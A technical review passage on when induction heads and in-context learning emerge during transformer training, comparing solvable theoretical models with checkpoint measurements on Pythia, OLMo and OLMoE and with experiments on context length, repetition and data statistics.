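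The Anthropic models were not used in the fit, so they can test the law. They were trained with a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens, or 128 sequences, per update. The law predicts 360 to 380 updates, or about 0.4 billion tokens, but the transition in the small models began at about 1 billion. If the number of updates instead levels off at 800 to 1,000, as the largest batches in the fit suggest, the prediction rises to a much closer 0.8 to 1.0 billion tokens. The discrepancy may also have arisen because Olsson and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, or because they identified the transition window by the in-context learning score instead of the prefix-matching score.

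A model whose induction heads form earlier is not necessarily better. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the batch size from 4 to 512 and kept the training data at one billion tokens, induction heads emerged after fewer updates. The final validation loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse, because larger batches leave fewer updates in the same token budget.

### What public checkpoints can resolve

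In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They then scored the heads in each circuit for known behaviours, including induction.

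Most models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Heads that copy the correct name into the answer appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the John and Mary task. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned the tasks no faster. On the John and Mary task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models learned at a pace closer to that of the 160 million parameter model. These results support the finding that model size has little effect on when induction heads form, and suggest that the same may be true of some abilities that depend on them.

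The figure of 2 billion tokens is imprecise because Pythia's checkpoints are far apart at that point in training. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every thousand steps after that. Step 512 comes at 1.1 billion tokens and step 1,000 at 2.1 billion, so a head that formed anywhere between them would first appear at 2.1 billion. The gap also limits what Pythia can show about model size, since induction heads could form considerably later in a larger model than in a smaller one and still first appear at the same checkpoint.

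*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares Pythia 1B with two models that trained for much longer. OLMo 1B is a standard transformer trained on 3 trillion tokens. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model trained on 5 trillion tokens. It sends each token through 8 of its 64 expert sub-networks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

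Xu scored heads on random 256-token sequences with one repeated token, and measured selectivity, a head's attention to the correct position divided by a baseline for other positions. Xu counts a head as an induction head when its selectivity reaches 50, which at this length means it puts roughly a sixth to a fifth of its attention on the correct position. Xu finds three or more induction heads at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. About two thirds of the induction heads in each final model reach this threshold within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. These circuits contain only three or four heads, so such percentages depend on one or two heads.

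The Pythia date is late because the main analysis skips from step 512 to step 3,000. A separate calibration in the same preprint includes step 1,000, where the best head already has a selectivity of 125. The head that ends up strongest in Pythia has a selectivity of 0.2 at 0.5 billion tokens and 3.9 at 1.1 billion, so its rise begins in the interval that contains the fitted law's estimate of 0.8 to 0.9 billion. This checks the law's consistency but doesn't test it independently, because Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia 1B in the fit.

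OLMo is harder to reconcile with the law. Its updates contain as many tokens as Pythia's, so the law predicts that induction heads form after 0.7 to 0.9 billion tokens, whether the context is 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. The reported figure is 23 billion, about 30 times as many.

Much of this difference comes from the criterion. The law dates the start of the best head's rise, whereas the 23 billion figure requires three heads above a high threshold. OLMo's final circuit has only three such heads, so this milestone waits for a circuit as large as the final one. By Xu's count of how many final heads have already appeared, two of the three pass at 10 billion tokens and one at 2 billion, which is OLMo 1B's first public checkpoint. (It comes earlier than the 4 billion that Aoyama and colleagues give for OLMo models, but still after the law's date.)

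However, another part of the preprint dates OLMo's first induction head to about 10 billion tokens. The 2 billion date is compatible with the law, because it means the head formed before the first public checkpoint. If the 10 billion date is right, OLMo was slower than Pythia, whose best head was already far above the threshold after the same 1,000 updates and the same number of tokens.

The training data could explain a real delay, but probably not one this large. Xu lists OLMo's corpus as DCLM, a collection of web text, and Pythia's as the Pile, which is more varied. Web text tends to contain fewer of the repeated word pairs that lead a model to form induction heads. Yet Aoyama and colleagues found fewer of these pairs in CC-100 than in the Pile and two other large corpora, and small models trained on CC-100 still formed induction heads within a few hundred million tokens.

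Most of the thirtyfold gap therefore probably comes from the criterion and the choice of checkpoints, though a severalfold delay is still possible. Scoring the OLMo checkpoints between 2 and 10 billion tokens would help settle this. According to Aoyama and colleagues, OLMo provides a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so there should be several in that range that the preprint did not use.

OLMoE cannot test the law, which predicts that its induction heads form at 1.1 to 1.3 billion tokens. Its first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and already contains at least five induction heads. The table compares the law's predictions with what each set of checkpoints can show.

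| Models | Date from the fitted law (billion tokens) | Observed (billion tokens) | Nearest checkpoints used (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, small | 0.4 | Transition at about 1 to 3 | Every 0.05 |
| Anthropic, full-scale | 0.4 | Transition at about 2.5 to 5 | 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.8 to 0.9 | Rise begins between 0.5 and 1.1; above threshold by 2.1 | 0.5, 1.1, 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.7 to 0.9 | First head by 2 or by 10; three heads by 23 | 2 (first public), 10, 23 |
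| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1.1 to 1.3 | At least five heads by 20 | 20 (first public) |

These checkpoints also don't show whether the parts form in the predicted order. In Xu's results, Pythia and OLMoE each reach the milestones for previous-token heads and induction heads at the same checkpoint. OLMo reaches the previous-token milestone later than the induction milestone, at 117 billion tokens, but that milestone requires 30 previous-token heads, and an induction head needs only one. Testing the order would require checkpoints a few dozen updates apart during the transition, which none of these three public models has.

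### Early induction heads are often replaced

In real models the ability persists but the heads behind it change, whereas solvable models describe a circuit that forms once and stays. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint where any head passed the threshold with those in the final model. The overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

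The overlap was low in OLMo because heads joined the circuit later. In the other two models, strong early heads also dropped out. OLMoE's two best induction heads at 20 billion tokens had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Each model had only one training run, and a rerun would probably involve different heads, but the set of heads in the circuit changed during training in all three.

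Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which direct much of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. Sinks made up half of all heads by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, more than ten times the token counts of the induction milestones. In OLMo their share jumped from 7% to 70% between two of the sampled checkpoints, so an abrupt change in attention patterns during training is not necessarily the induction transition.

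To test whether the former induction heads still contributed to induction, Xu removed them and measured accuracy on the synthetic induction task. In Pythia, where they later became sinks, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but had no effect at the end of training. In OLMoE, removing them still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end. Its two strongest early heads had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which can help a later head find what came next. The final effects are small in absolute terms because accuracy was only 4–5% by then, so Xu compared them with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

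Tigges and colleagues saw a related pattern in Pythia, where some heads showed a behaviour less strongly as training went on but task performance did not fall. They report that the overall algorithm tends to persist even when different heads carry it out.

Because of this turnover, tracing the final model's induction heads back through training dates the transition far too late, since some of those heads joined long after the ability appeared. In Xu's data, the complete final set is in place only at 80 billion tokens in Pythia, 1.7 trillion in OLMoE and 3 trillion in OLMo. The theory describes the first circuit to form, not its replacements, so researchers should compare a solvable model with the highest score of any head at each checkpoint.

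## Does text behave like the data that solvable models assume?

Solvable models differ most clearly from measurements on text in the effect of context length. In the induction-head model of Muşat and colleagues, doubling the number of item-label pairs N quadruples the number of updates before the head forms, because the correct token starts with only a small share of the attention in both layers. In the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to models trained on text, doubling the context multiplies the number of updates by 2^(−0.62), a cut of about 35%.

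Each update then covers twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens needed rises by about 30%. The N² formula implies an eightfold rise in tokens if the number of sequences per update stays the same. For text, the formula would therefore give the wrong direction for the change in updates and overstate the increase in tokens.

### Three effects of a longer context

Aoyama and colleagues explain the reversal by three things that change as the context gets longer:

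- Each update contains more tokens. A language model predicts every token in its window, so a longer window gives more predictions per update and a less noisy gradient.
- The window contains more repeated word pairs, which reward copying.
- Retrieval becomes harder, because the earlier occurrence can lie further back and more tokens compete for attention.

The model of Muşat and colleagues contains only the harder retrieval. It is trained on the exact gradient averaged over all possible sequences, so extra data cannot improve its updates. Its loss depends only on the answer to the final query, so a longer sequence adds no predictions. The query always repeats exactly one earlier item, so a longer sequence also adds wrong answers but no further repetition.

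The fitted law roughly shows how much the number of tokens per update explains. Like doubling the context, doubling the batch size doubles the tokens per update, but it leaves each window unchanged and cuts the number of updates by 23%. Doubling the context and halving the batch would keep the tokens per update the same, but the law would still give 16% fewer updates, whereas the solvable model gives four times as many.

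The 16% is uncertain because Aoyama and colleagues mostly varied context length and batch size in separate series of runs. In the runs they repeated with several seeds, each doubling of the context between 256 and 1,024 tokens cut the number of updates by about 31%, and each doubling of the batch between 16 and 128 sequences cut it by about 33%. Both doublings put twice as many tokens in each update, so these similar cuts would leave context length with almost no effect of its own. Neither that result nor the 16% is close to a fourfold rise.

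One reason may be that a long window of text also contains short prediction problems. The model learns from predicting the 50th token, which has 49 tokens before it whether the window ends at 64 or at 1,024. In the sequences of Muşat and colleagues, the model learns only from predicting the one position that has the whole sequence before it.

The trend in text may also reverse at long contexts. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the context from 64 to 4,096 tokens, with batches of 128 sequences, induction heads appeared to form later at the long end of that range. They suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but they do not know whether retrieval difficulty caused the delay or whether the reversal would occur in other settings. If their explanation is right, the fitted law applies only to contexts short enough for the benefits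 to keep growing, and the solvable model correctly predicts the direction of the effect at longer contexts.

### How a search for one token creates a plateau

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, isolated the retrieval effect. Sparse attention is attention concentrated on a few tokens, as in an induction head. In their simplest task, each sequence has T random vectors with d components each, and the target is W*x_T, a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model outputs

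y = W Σ_t softmax(a)_t x_t

and has to learn both the transformation W and the attention scores a. The scores are trainable numbers, one per position, and do not depend on what the tokens are.

Attention starts uniform and W starts at zero. For large T and d, Zucchet and colleagues reduce gradient flow to two numbers: w, which measures how far W has grown in the direction of W*, and Δa, the score of the relevant position minus the score of any other. Early in training these follow

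dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa)/(T√d)

dΔa/dt ≈ w/(T√d)

At first only w grows, because attending to the right vector does not help until W does something useful with it. Even w grows slowly, since the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the average that W receives. Once w has grown, raising Δa lowers the loss, and a higher Δa in turn makes w grow faster. The time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε is approximately

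t ≈ (T√d/2) · ln(2εT√d)

Doubling the sequence length therefore slightly more than doubles the length of the plateau. In simulations, the plateau length grew as T^0.99 · d^0.49, so the logarithm made little difference over the tested range. As in the model of Muşat and colleagues, the plateau is finite when training starts from zero weights, and it comes from diluted attention. This model's plateau grows with T instead of T² because the model has only one attention pattern to learn.

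Zucchet and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on a harder version, in which the relevant vector could be at any position and an extra feature marked it. The plateau still lengthened with T and d, but the exponents changed to 0.80 and 1.29. The theory therefore gave the right direction in this case, but not exponents usable for a forecast.

Their last task, associative recall, requires in-context learning. It has the same form as the task of Muşat and colleagues, with pairs of tokens in place of items and labels. Transformers with layer normalisation and MLPs solved it by forming an induction head. The time to reach 5% accuracy followed

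0.55 · V^0.79 · N^2.25

where V is the number of distinct tokens and N the number of pairs. Doubling the pairs made the wait about 4.8 times as long. The two attention patterns formed together, in a single transition. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is high because each pattern adds its own contribution, although they leave the test of this idea to later work. It is also how the square arises in the equations of Muşat and colleagues.

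This result is good evidence that the N² formula does not depend on the unrealistic parts of the solvable architecture. Standard transformers follow it fairly closely when their training data resemble the data the theory assumes. When they train on text, the effect of lengthening the context changes sign, so the failure comes mostly from the assumptions about data. The table shows the effect of doubling the context in each case, with a fixed number of sequences per update.

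| Setting | Updates before emergence | Tokens before emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer solvable induction head | × 4 | × 8 |
| One relevant token, solvable model | × 2 | × 4 |
| One relevant token, transformers | × 1.7 | × 3.5 |
| Associative recall, transformers | × 4.8 | × 9.5 |
| Text, fitted law | × 0.65 | × 1.3 |

### What repetition does to the wait

Text differs from these tasks partly because it is repetitive. In one of the two forms of repetition that Zucchet and colleagues added to their tasks, the relevant token appears B times in the same sequence. Uniform attention then gives those copies B/T of the weight in total, instead of 1/T, so the plateau becomes proportional to T√d/B. If B grew in proportion to the sequence length T, longer sequences would not lengthen the plateau.

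Copies do not accumulate that quickly in text. Aoyama and colleagues' statistics for their training corpus, CC-100, imply that each distinct token occurs on average 1.2 times in a window of 64 tokens and 1.8 times in a window of 1,024, so T/B grows about tenfold when the window grows sixteenfold. These are averages, and a name or technical term can recur many times in one passage, so the words that recur most may drive the formation of the heads. Even so, such repetition could offset only part of the delay.

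The other form is repetition across sequences, in which one particular vector fills the relevant position with probability p. The model learns the correct output for this vector early, and this is enough to draw attention to the right position, which then speeds up learning for all other vectors. The plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, the plateau is about 17% shorter when 10% of sequences use the same vector, and about 75% shorter when half of them do.

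On associative recall, the induction head emerged up to four times as fast with repetition within sequences and up to twice as fast with repetition across sequences, measured on test sequences without repetition. With too much repetition, the transformers learned rules that did not generalise. For example, if the query token appears several times in the context, a model can do well by choosing that token's most frequent partner without finding any particular match.

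In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models to label images using image-label pairs in the context. In-context learning emerged when the data had many rare classes and were bursty, meaning that items appeared in clusters. It was stronger when the same item could have different labels in different sequences. When the data lacked these properties, the models tended to store the labels in their weights. According to Zucchet and colleagues, burstiness favours in-context learning because it makes the induction head form earlier.

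*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that language models also had higher in-context accuracy when their training sequences were burstier, and suggests that these sequences contained fewer distractions. The study measured accuracy after pretraining, however, so it does not show that burstiness made the ability appear sooner.

### Frequency and reliability of repeated pairs

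Aoyama and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on timing more directly. They cut text into 64-token windows and selected them so that a set proportion contained at least one repeated word pair. Raising this proportion made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply (rank correlation 0.93), but it did not significantly move the emergence point (−0.64, p = 0.12). When only 30% of windows contained a repeated pair, induction heads did not form.

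The missing shift is some evidence against the solvable models. In these models, if half the sequences contained nothing to copy, the average gradient towards copying would be roughly half as large, and gradient flow would take about twice as long to reach the transition. But the experiment had few settings, and the correlation is in the expected direction, so the result does not rule out a moderate shift.

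Counting windows with a repeated pair is a coarse measure, so Aoyama and colleagues also defined two finer ones. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the window. Reliability, P_B, is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

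In one experiment, 60 two-layer models were trained on artificial text generated from the word-pair statistics of CC-100. Each model's training text had a different combination of frequency and reliability, imposed on the second half of each 64-token sequence. Induction heads did not form when either value was low enough, but reliability mattered more. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 as long as reliability was at least 0.3, but they never formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when frequency was 0.9. This is probably because copying is right only one time in ten at that reliability.

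From these runs they fitted a boundary, which marks where the best head should reach a prefix-matching score of one half:

P_B = 0.156 · P_A^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, the power is about 2.4, so the reliability has to be about 0.37. Halving the frequency raises the required reliability by 30%. The boundary is only approximate, since heads formed at the same frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of only 0.3, where the fitted curve gives a score of about 0.24.

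The boundary does not hold for natural text. In 64-token windows of CC-100, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of 0.30, and the curve it comes from predicts a prefix-matching score near zero. Yet models trained on CC-100 with a context of 64 tokens did form induction heads. Little of the gap is explained by the fact that the artificial sequences had their set frequency only in the second half. Even if every repeat in the natural windows fell in the second half, the required reliability would still be 0.23.

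A more likely explanation is that averages hide the useful cases. In the artificial data, every token has the same chance of taking part in a repeated pair. In natural text, a surname may follow a first name almost every time, while "the" is followed by a different word nearly every time. A head can learn from the reliable pairs even if the average is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether their uniform rates are a reasonable approximation of language. Solvable models are even more uniform, since in associative recall every scored query has an earlier match and copying is always right.

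In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial languages that differed in local dependency (whether a token affects which token comes next), in whether tokens fell into categories whose members had similar successors, and in the shape of the word-frequency distribution. One shape was Zipfian, as in natural language, where a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

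Every language with local dependency produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, but none did when both were 0.1. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, close to the boundary, only the language that combined local dependency, categories and Zipfian word frequencies produced them. Zipfian word frequencies therefore seem to matter mainly when there is barely enough repetition for induction heads to form.

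Without local dependency, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even when repetition was frequent and reliable. This does not show that induction requires local dependency, because some of these models still copied repeated tokens by other measures, which Aoyama and colleagues could not explain, and the transformers of Zucchet and colleagues formed induction heads on randomly chosen pairs. Aoyama and colleagues also tested only whether heads formed by the end of training, so their experiments do not show how word frequencies or categories affect when they form.

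### Correlated, uneven and mixed data

Solvable models make four other assumptions that text violates: the items in a sequence are independent, the inputs vary equally in all directions, every sequence contains the same kind of task, and each sequence contains a new instance of that task.

Neighbouring words in text are far from independent. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, solved a linear attention model of in-context regression with correlated examples. If the query is independent of the examples, a prompt of ℓ correlated examples gives the same error as a shorter prompt of independent ones, with length

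ℓ_eff = ℓ · (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

Here ρ is the variance of the noise in the answers, and k₂ is the average, over examples, of the sum of an example's squared correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself. For independent examples, k₂ is 1. With k₂ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, 100 correlated examples are equivalent to about 43 independent ones. The formula holds when correlations span a short distance compared with the length of the prompt. If the query is also correlated with the examples, the error falls, much more with softmax attention than with linear attention.

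Letey and colleagues' result concerns a model's error after training. Their effective length, ℓ_eff, is the number of independent pieces of evidence, whereas N in the induction-head model is the number of competitors for attention. Substituting ℓ_eff for N in the N² formula therefore doesn't show that correlated text speeds up emergence. In the linear attention equations of Zhang and colleagues, context length cancels out of the waiting time. If the same holds for correlated examples, correlations would raise the final loss and leave the waiting time nearly unchanged.

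Uneven inputs have a clearer effect on timing. When Zucchet and colleagues repeat one vector across sequences, the inputs vary more in that direction than in others, and the plateau gets shorter. Zhang and colleagues' regression model with separate keys and queries learns high-variance components first, so concentrating the variance in a few directions makes the first drop in loss come earlier and the last come later. Both theories imply that the uneven statistics of text should make in-context learning start earlier and take longer to finish than a model with equal variances predicts.

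*Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) found that transformers trained on several classes of function at once usually left the plateau sooner than those trained on one, although some pairs of tasks did not help each other. People would usually expect more tasks to take longer to learn.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derived this effect in a linear attention model. The hidden regression vector comes either from one distribution covering q directions or, with equal probability, from one of two narrower distributions that share some directions and together cover the same q. Shared directions contribute to both tasks, so they have twice the average variance of the others and grow first. Their growth raises the value weight that all directions use, and the remaining directions then follow quickly. For small starting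 weights, the mixture shortens the main wait by a factor of

(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

where κ is the fraction of the q directions that both tasks share. The factor is smallest, at about 0.83, when κ is about 0.17. A mixture of two tasks can therefore save at most 17%, and it saves nothing if the tasks have no direction in common. The derivation assumes a fixed relation between the growth of shared and unshared directions, which simulations support.

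Kwon and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model on linear, sparse and leaky-ReLU regression (a simple nonlinear kind) together. Its loss dropped much sooner than when it trained on any one of them alone, so the 17% limit for two linear tasks probably understates the effect of a richer mixture. Because text mixes many tasks, a solvable model with a single task may overestimate how long in-context learning takes to emerge, but nobody can yet say by how much.

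Reusing associations across sequences could help or hinder the emergence of in-context learning. In most solvable models, each sequence has new labels or a new hidden vector, so the weights cannot store the answers. In text, "York" follows "New" in many documents, and a model can learn this without using the context. Moderate repetition across sequences sped up emergence in experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, but in Bai and Huang's solvable model, reusing a small set of prompts led to memorisation.

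Text probably lies between these extremes, because common pairs recur across documents while rare names and terms keep appearing in new combinations. Chan and colleagues found that models learned both from context and in their weights when the training data had a Zipfian distribution. This suggests that stable word pairs need not prevent induction heads from forming, but it doesn't establish whether they speed up or delay the transition. Testing that would require varying the share of stable pairs in the text while keeping repetition within each window the same.

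## Which simplifications of the model change the timing?

With suitable data, the solvable induction-head model roughly predicts how context length affects when in-context learning emerges, as associative-recall experiments by Zucchet and colleagues showed. It can still be wrong about how long in-context learning takes to emerge at a given length, which part of the circuit causes the delay, and how many stages a model passes through first.

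### Linear attention and merged matrices

In Zhang and colleagues' regression models, replacing softmax with linear attention did not change the number of drops in the loss. But the part of training that matters for timing is harder to analyse with softmax attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies softmax attention with several heads, whose key and query weights first grow and later shrink. The wait before a transition depends on the early growth, which the paper's main theorem does not explain, though it partly explains the later stage. The paper separately analyses the early stage in a two-head model with an approximate loss.

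Merging the key and query matrices has a larger known effect, since in linear attention it changes both the number of drops in the loss and the wait before they occur. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) found a smaller difference in a similar comparison. When training prompts were scarce, the merged and separate versions had similar training curves, although the separate version ended with lower error on new prompts. When prompts were plentiful, both reached similar final weights, which the paper uses to justify merging. That is a good argument for merging when studying what a model learns, but a weaker one when studying timing, because Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus shrink as the starting weights grow, so a comparison that starts from larger weights could miss the difference.

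Theorists still often merge the key and query matrices, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) does for softmax attention. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) keeps them separate and finds that the key and query weights stay small while the other weights grow. If the other weights are treated as fixed, the key and query weights follow a linear differential equation, so they grow exponentially, and the time they take to become large depends logarithmically on their starting size. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result.

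How a model stores its attention weights can also affect where attention ends up. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026), how fast the query-key weights learn relative to the output-value weights determines whether attention keeps sharpening or settles early, for example with 40% on the distinctive tokens. A researcher who identifies when an induction head forms by a fixed attention threshold could therefore detect it late, or not at all, even though the head has finished learning.

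### Layers, heads and starting weights

In models trained on text, the transition generally requires a second layer, but further layers seem to have little effect on when it happens. It does not require MLPs, since the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained went through it both with and without them. That comparison does not show whether MLPs change the timing slightly, and none of the studies of text discussed so far isolates their effect.

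MLPs also make the theory harder to check. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their copying behaviour because analysing the weights is much more complicated in large models with MLPs. A theorem about the order in which particular weights grow therefore has no simple counterpart there.

The number of heads affects the timing. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes two-layer networks with eight heads in the second layer, all of which developed some induction behaviour. When the network was retrained with only one of these heads active throughout, each head could still learn the task, but the transition came somewhat later than in the full network, and at a different time for each head. A solvable model with one head per layer therefore probably overestimates the time before the transition.

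The head that learned fastest when trained alone also became the strongest in the full network, as one would expect if heads compete to reduce the loss. But the second head to emerge in the full network was one of the slower ones when trained alone. Heads influence each other, so one can't infer the timing for a full network from its fastest head.

Muşat and colleagues also keep the residual stream in separate parts, whereas an induction head in a standard transformer has to learn which directions of the stream hold the current token and which hold the previous one. They argue that separate parts are equivalent to a very wide residual stream, in which different signals barely overlap. The weak effect of model size on timing in text is compatible with this but is only indirect evidence.

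The assumption that weights start near zero most needs testing. Changing the scale of the starting weights distinguishes between the solvable models better than any other experiment, but none of the studies of text discussed so far changes only that scale and measures when induction heads form.

### Which part of the circuit sets the date

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses a method called clamping to find out which parts of the circuit cause the plateau. Clamping fixes a chosen computation at its correct form from the first training step and lets the network learn the rest.

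The toy model is a version of the three-factor case with vectors in place of single weights. If one vector starts at its final value, learning is faster but still has a plateau. If two do, the loss falls exponentially from the start. A remaining plateau therefore suggests that at least two parts the model has yet to learn depend on each other.

The table shows what happened to the training loss as the network learned to label an image from two labelled examples.

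| Computation supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar to the unaided network |
| Whole previous-token head, with its output kept separate | Still a sudden drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
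| Previous-token head and copying | Close to exponential |
| Everything except copying | Exponential, with no plateau |

The results suggest that the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and copying interact. Earlier work concentrated on the first two because copying looked easy. The third row also comes closest to testing the separated residual stream, but it supplies the previous-token head at the same time, so it cannot distinguish the two effects.

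The data determines which part causes a delay. Increasing the number of image classes slowed matching but not copying, and increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the full transition. The paper suggests that a larger vocabulary could similarly delay induction heads in language models. Consistent with this, Zucchet and colleagues found that the wait before models learned associative recall grew with the number of distinct tokens.

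In the model of Muşat and colleagues, copying is never the bottleneck, because the output weight emerges long before the rest of the circuit. This is partly because the symmetry of their data lets a single number control copying for every label, so each training sequence improves copying for all labels at once. A network with learned embeddings trains on each label less often as the number of labels grows. The solvable model may therefore understate how much copying delays in-context learning. The clamping experiments may instead understate the contribution of dilution, which causes the N² delay, because there is almost no dilution with only two pairs in the context.

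### Does the previous-token head form first or last?

Muşat and colleagues prove that the first-layer weight, which produces attention to the previous token, emerges last. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found a similar order in a different minimal model. In their model, a matrix controls which tokens the second layer matches, and a vector controls how far back the first layer attends. Starting from uniform weights, the first step of gradient descent pushes the matrix towards matching each token with itself, but it mostly pushes the vector towards the current token instead of the previous one. Attention to the previous token becomes dominant only at the second step, because the first layer's gradient depends on what the second layer has learned.

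In small language models, previous-token heads instead form before induction heads, as in the training stages Hoogland and colleagues found. This conflicts with the proven order less than it seems to, because that order applies to weights, not to visible attention patterns.

The remaining difference is why the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. In both solvable models, doing so brings almost no benefit until a later layer uses the result. In text, it probably helps immediately. At the word "York", a model that attends to the previous word, "New", can raise the probability of "City" or "Times" without an induction head. The solvable tasks remove this benefit because Edelman and colleagues use sequences in which the next token depends only on the current one, and Muşat and colleagues use random pairs and score only the final answer.

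If this explanation is right, a language model already has one part of the circuit when the induction head starts to form. The solvable model would then predict a wait proportional to N instead of N², as it does with blended keys. This would reduce, but not remove, its disagreement with results from models trained on text about how context length affects the wait.

None of the studies here tests this explanation. One test would use artificial text generated from word-pair statistics, like that of Aoyama and colleagues. The token before the current one has little direct value in such text, so if the explanation is right, previous-token heads should form later relative to induction heads than they do in natural text.

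### How a simpler solution delays a better one

Edelman and colleagues also studied how an easy partial solution affects the timing. Each of their training sequences comes from a new Markov chain, a random process with two or three possible tokens and a table of probabilities for moving from one token to the next. The tables vary at random, so the model has to estimate each one from the sequence itself. If token i has appeared n times before and token j followed it c times, a near-optimal estimate that j comes next is

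(c + 1)/(n + k)

where k is the number of possible tokens. With three tokens, seven earlier appearances of i and four of them followed by j, the estimate is 5/10, or one half. A "statistical induction head" computes this by attending to every token that followed an earlier i, not just to one match.

Two-layer transformers learned this in stages. They first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then predicted each token according to how often it had appeared in the sequence, and stayed near this single-token solution for a long time. Their loss then dropped rapidly a second time, bringing them close to the optimum. One-layer transformers never had this second drop.

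To test whether the intermediate solution helped or hindered learning, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token frequencies carried no information. The transformers then learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. This is fairly strong evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one. It isn't conclusive, because the change requires every chain to visit all its tokens equally often, and that restriction may make the task easier for other reasons.

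The minimal model can represent the single-token solution but spent little or no time at it. This simplification clearly changes the timing, since the model reproduces the final circuit without most of the delay. Its equations still suggest how the delay arises. If the second layer's matrix stays nearly uniform while the first layer learns to attend to the current token, the model counts token frequencies. Edelman and colleagues note that this can happen if the starting weights or the learning rate are small, because the second layer then changes too little to guide the first layer's learning.

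Harder versions of the task have more stages. When the next token depended on the two before it, transformers with three heads per layer passed through four stages, the last three using statistics of single tokens, token pairs and three-token sequences in turn. Models with one head per layer did no better than the token-pair solution. A single-head theory could therefore predict a late transition that doesn't occur in the real model, or fail to predict an ability that requires several heads.

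### When a rival solution helps

A competing solution can also make in-context learning emerge earlier. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. Each of the 12,800 image classes kept the same label throughout training, and one of the two context images always belonged to the same class as the third. The network could therefore either copy the label from the context or use a label memorized during training.

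In-context learning, measured as accuracy when the context assigned new labels, rose early and then faded. It was replaced by a hybrid strategy in which the network looked in the context for the label it had learned to associate with the third image, then copied that label even if it was next to the wrong image. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

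The two strategies use the same second layer. Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints and found that this hardly changed behaviour at any checkpoint after the initial plateau. The first-layer heads did change during training, switching from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

This sharing affects when in-context learning emerges. When Singh and colleagues gave every sequence new labels, so that only in-context learning could work, a network trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished the standard run. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they took it between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training. Before that it had learned too little, and afterwards it had probably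 become too specialised.

Their mathematical model represents each strategy as a product of three vectors:

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) · ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + r‖ad‖²

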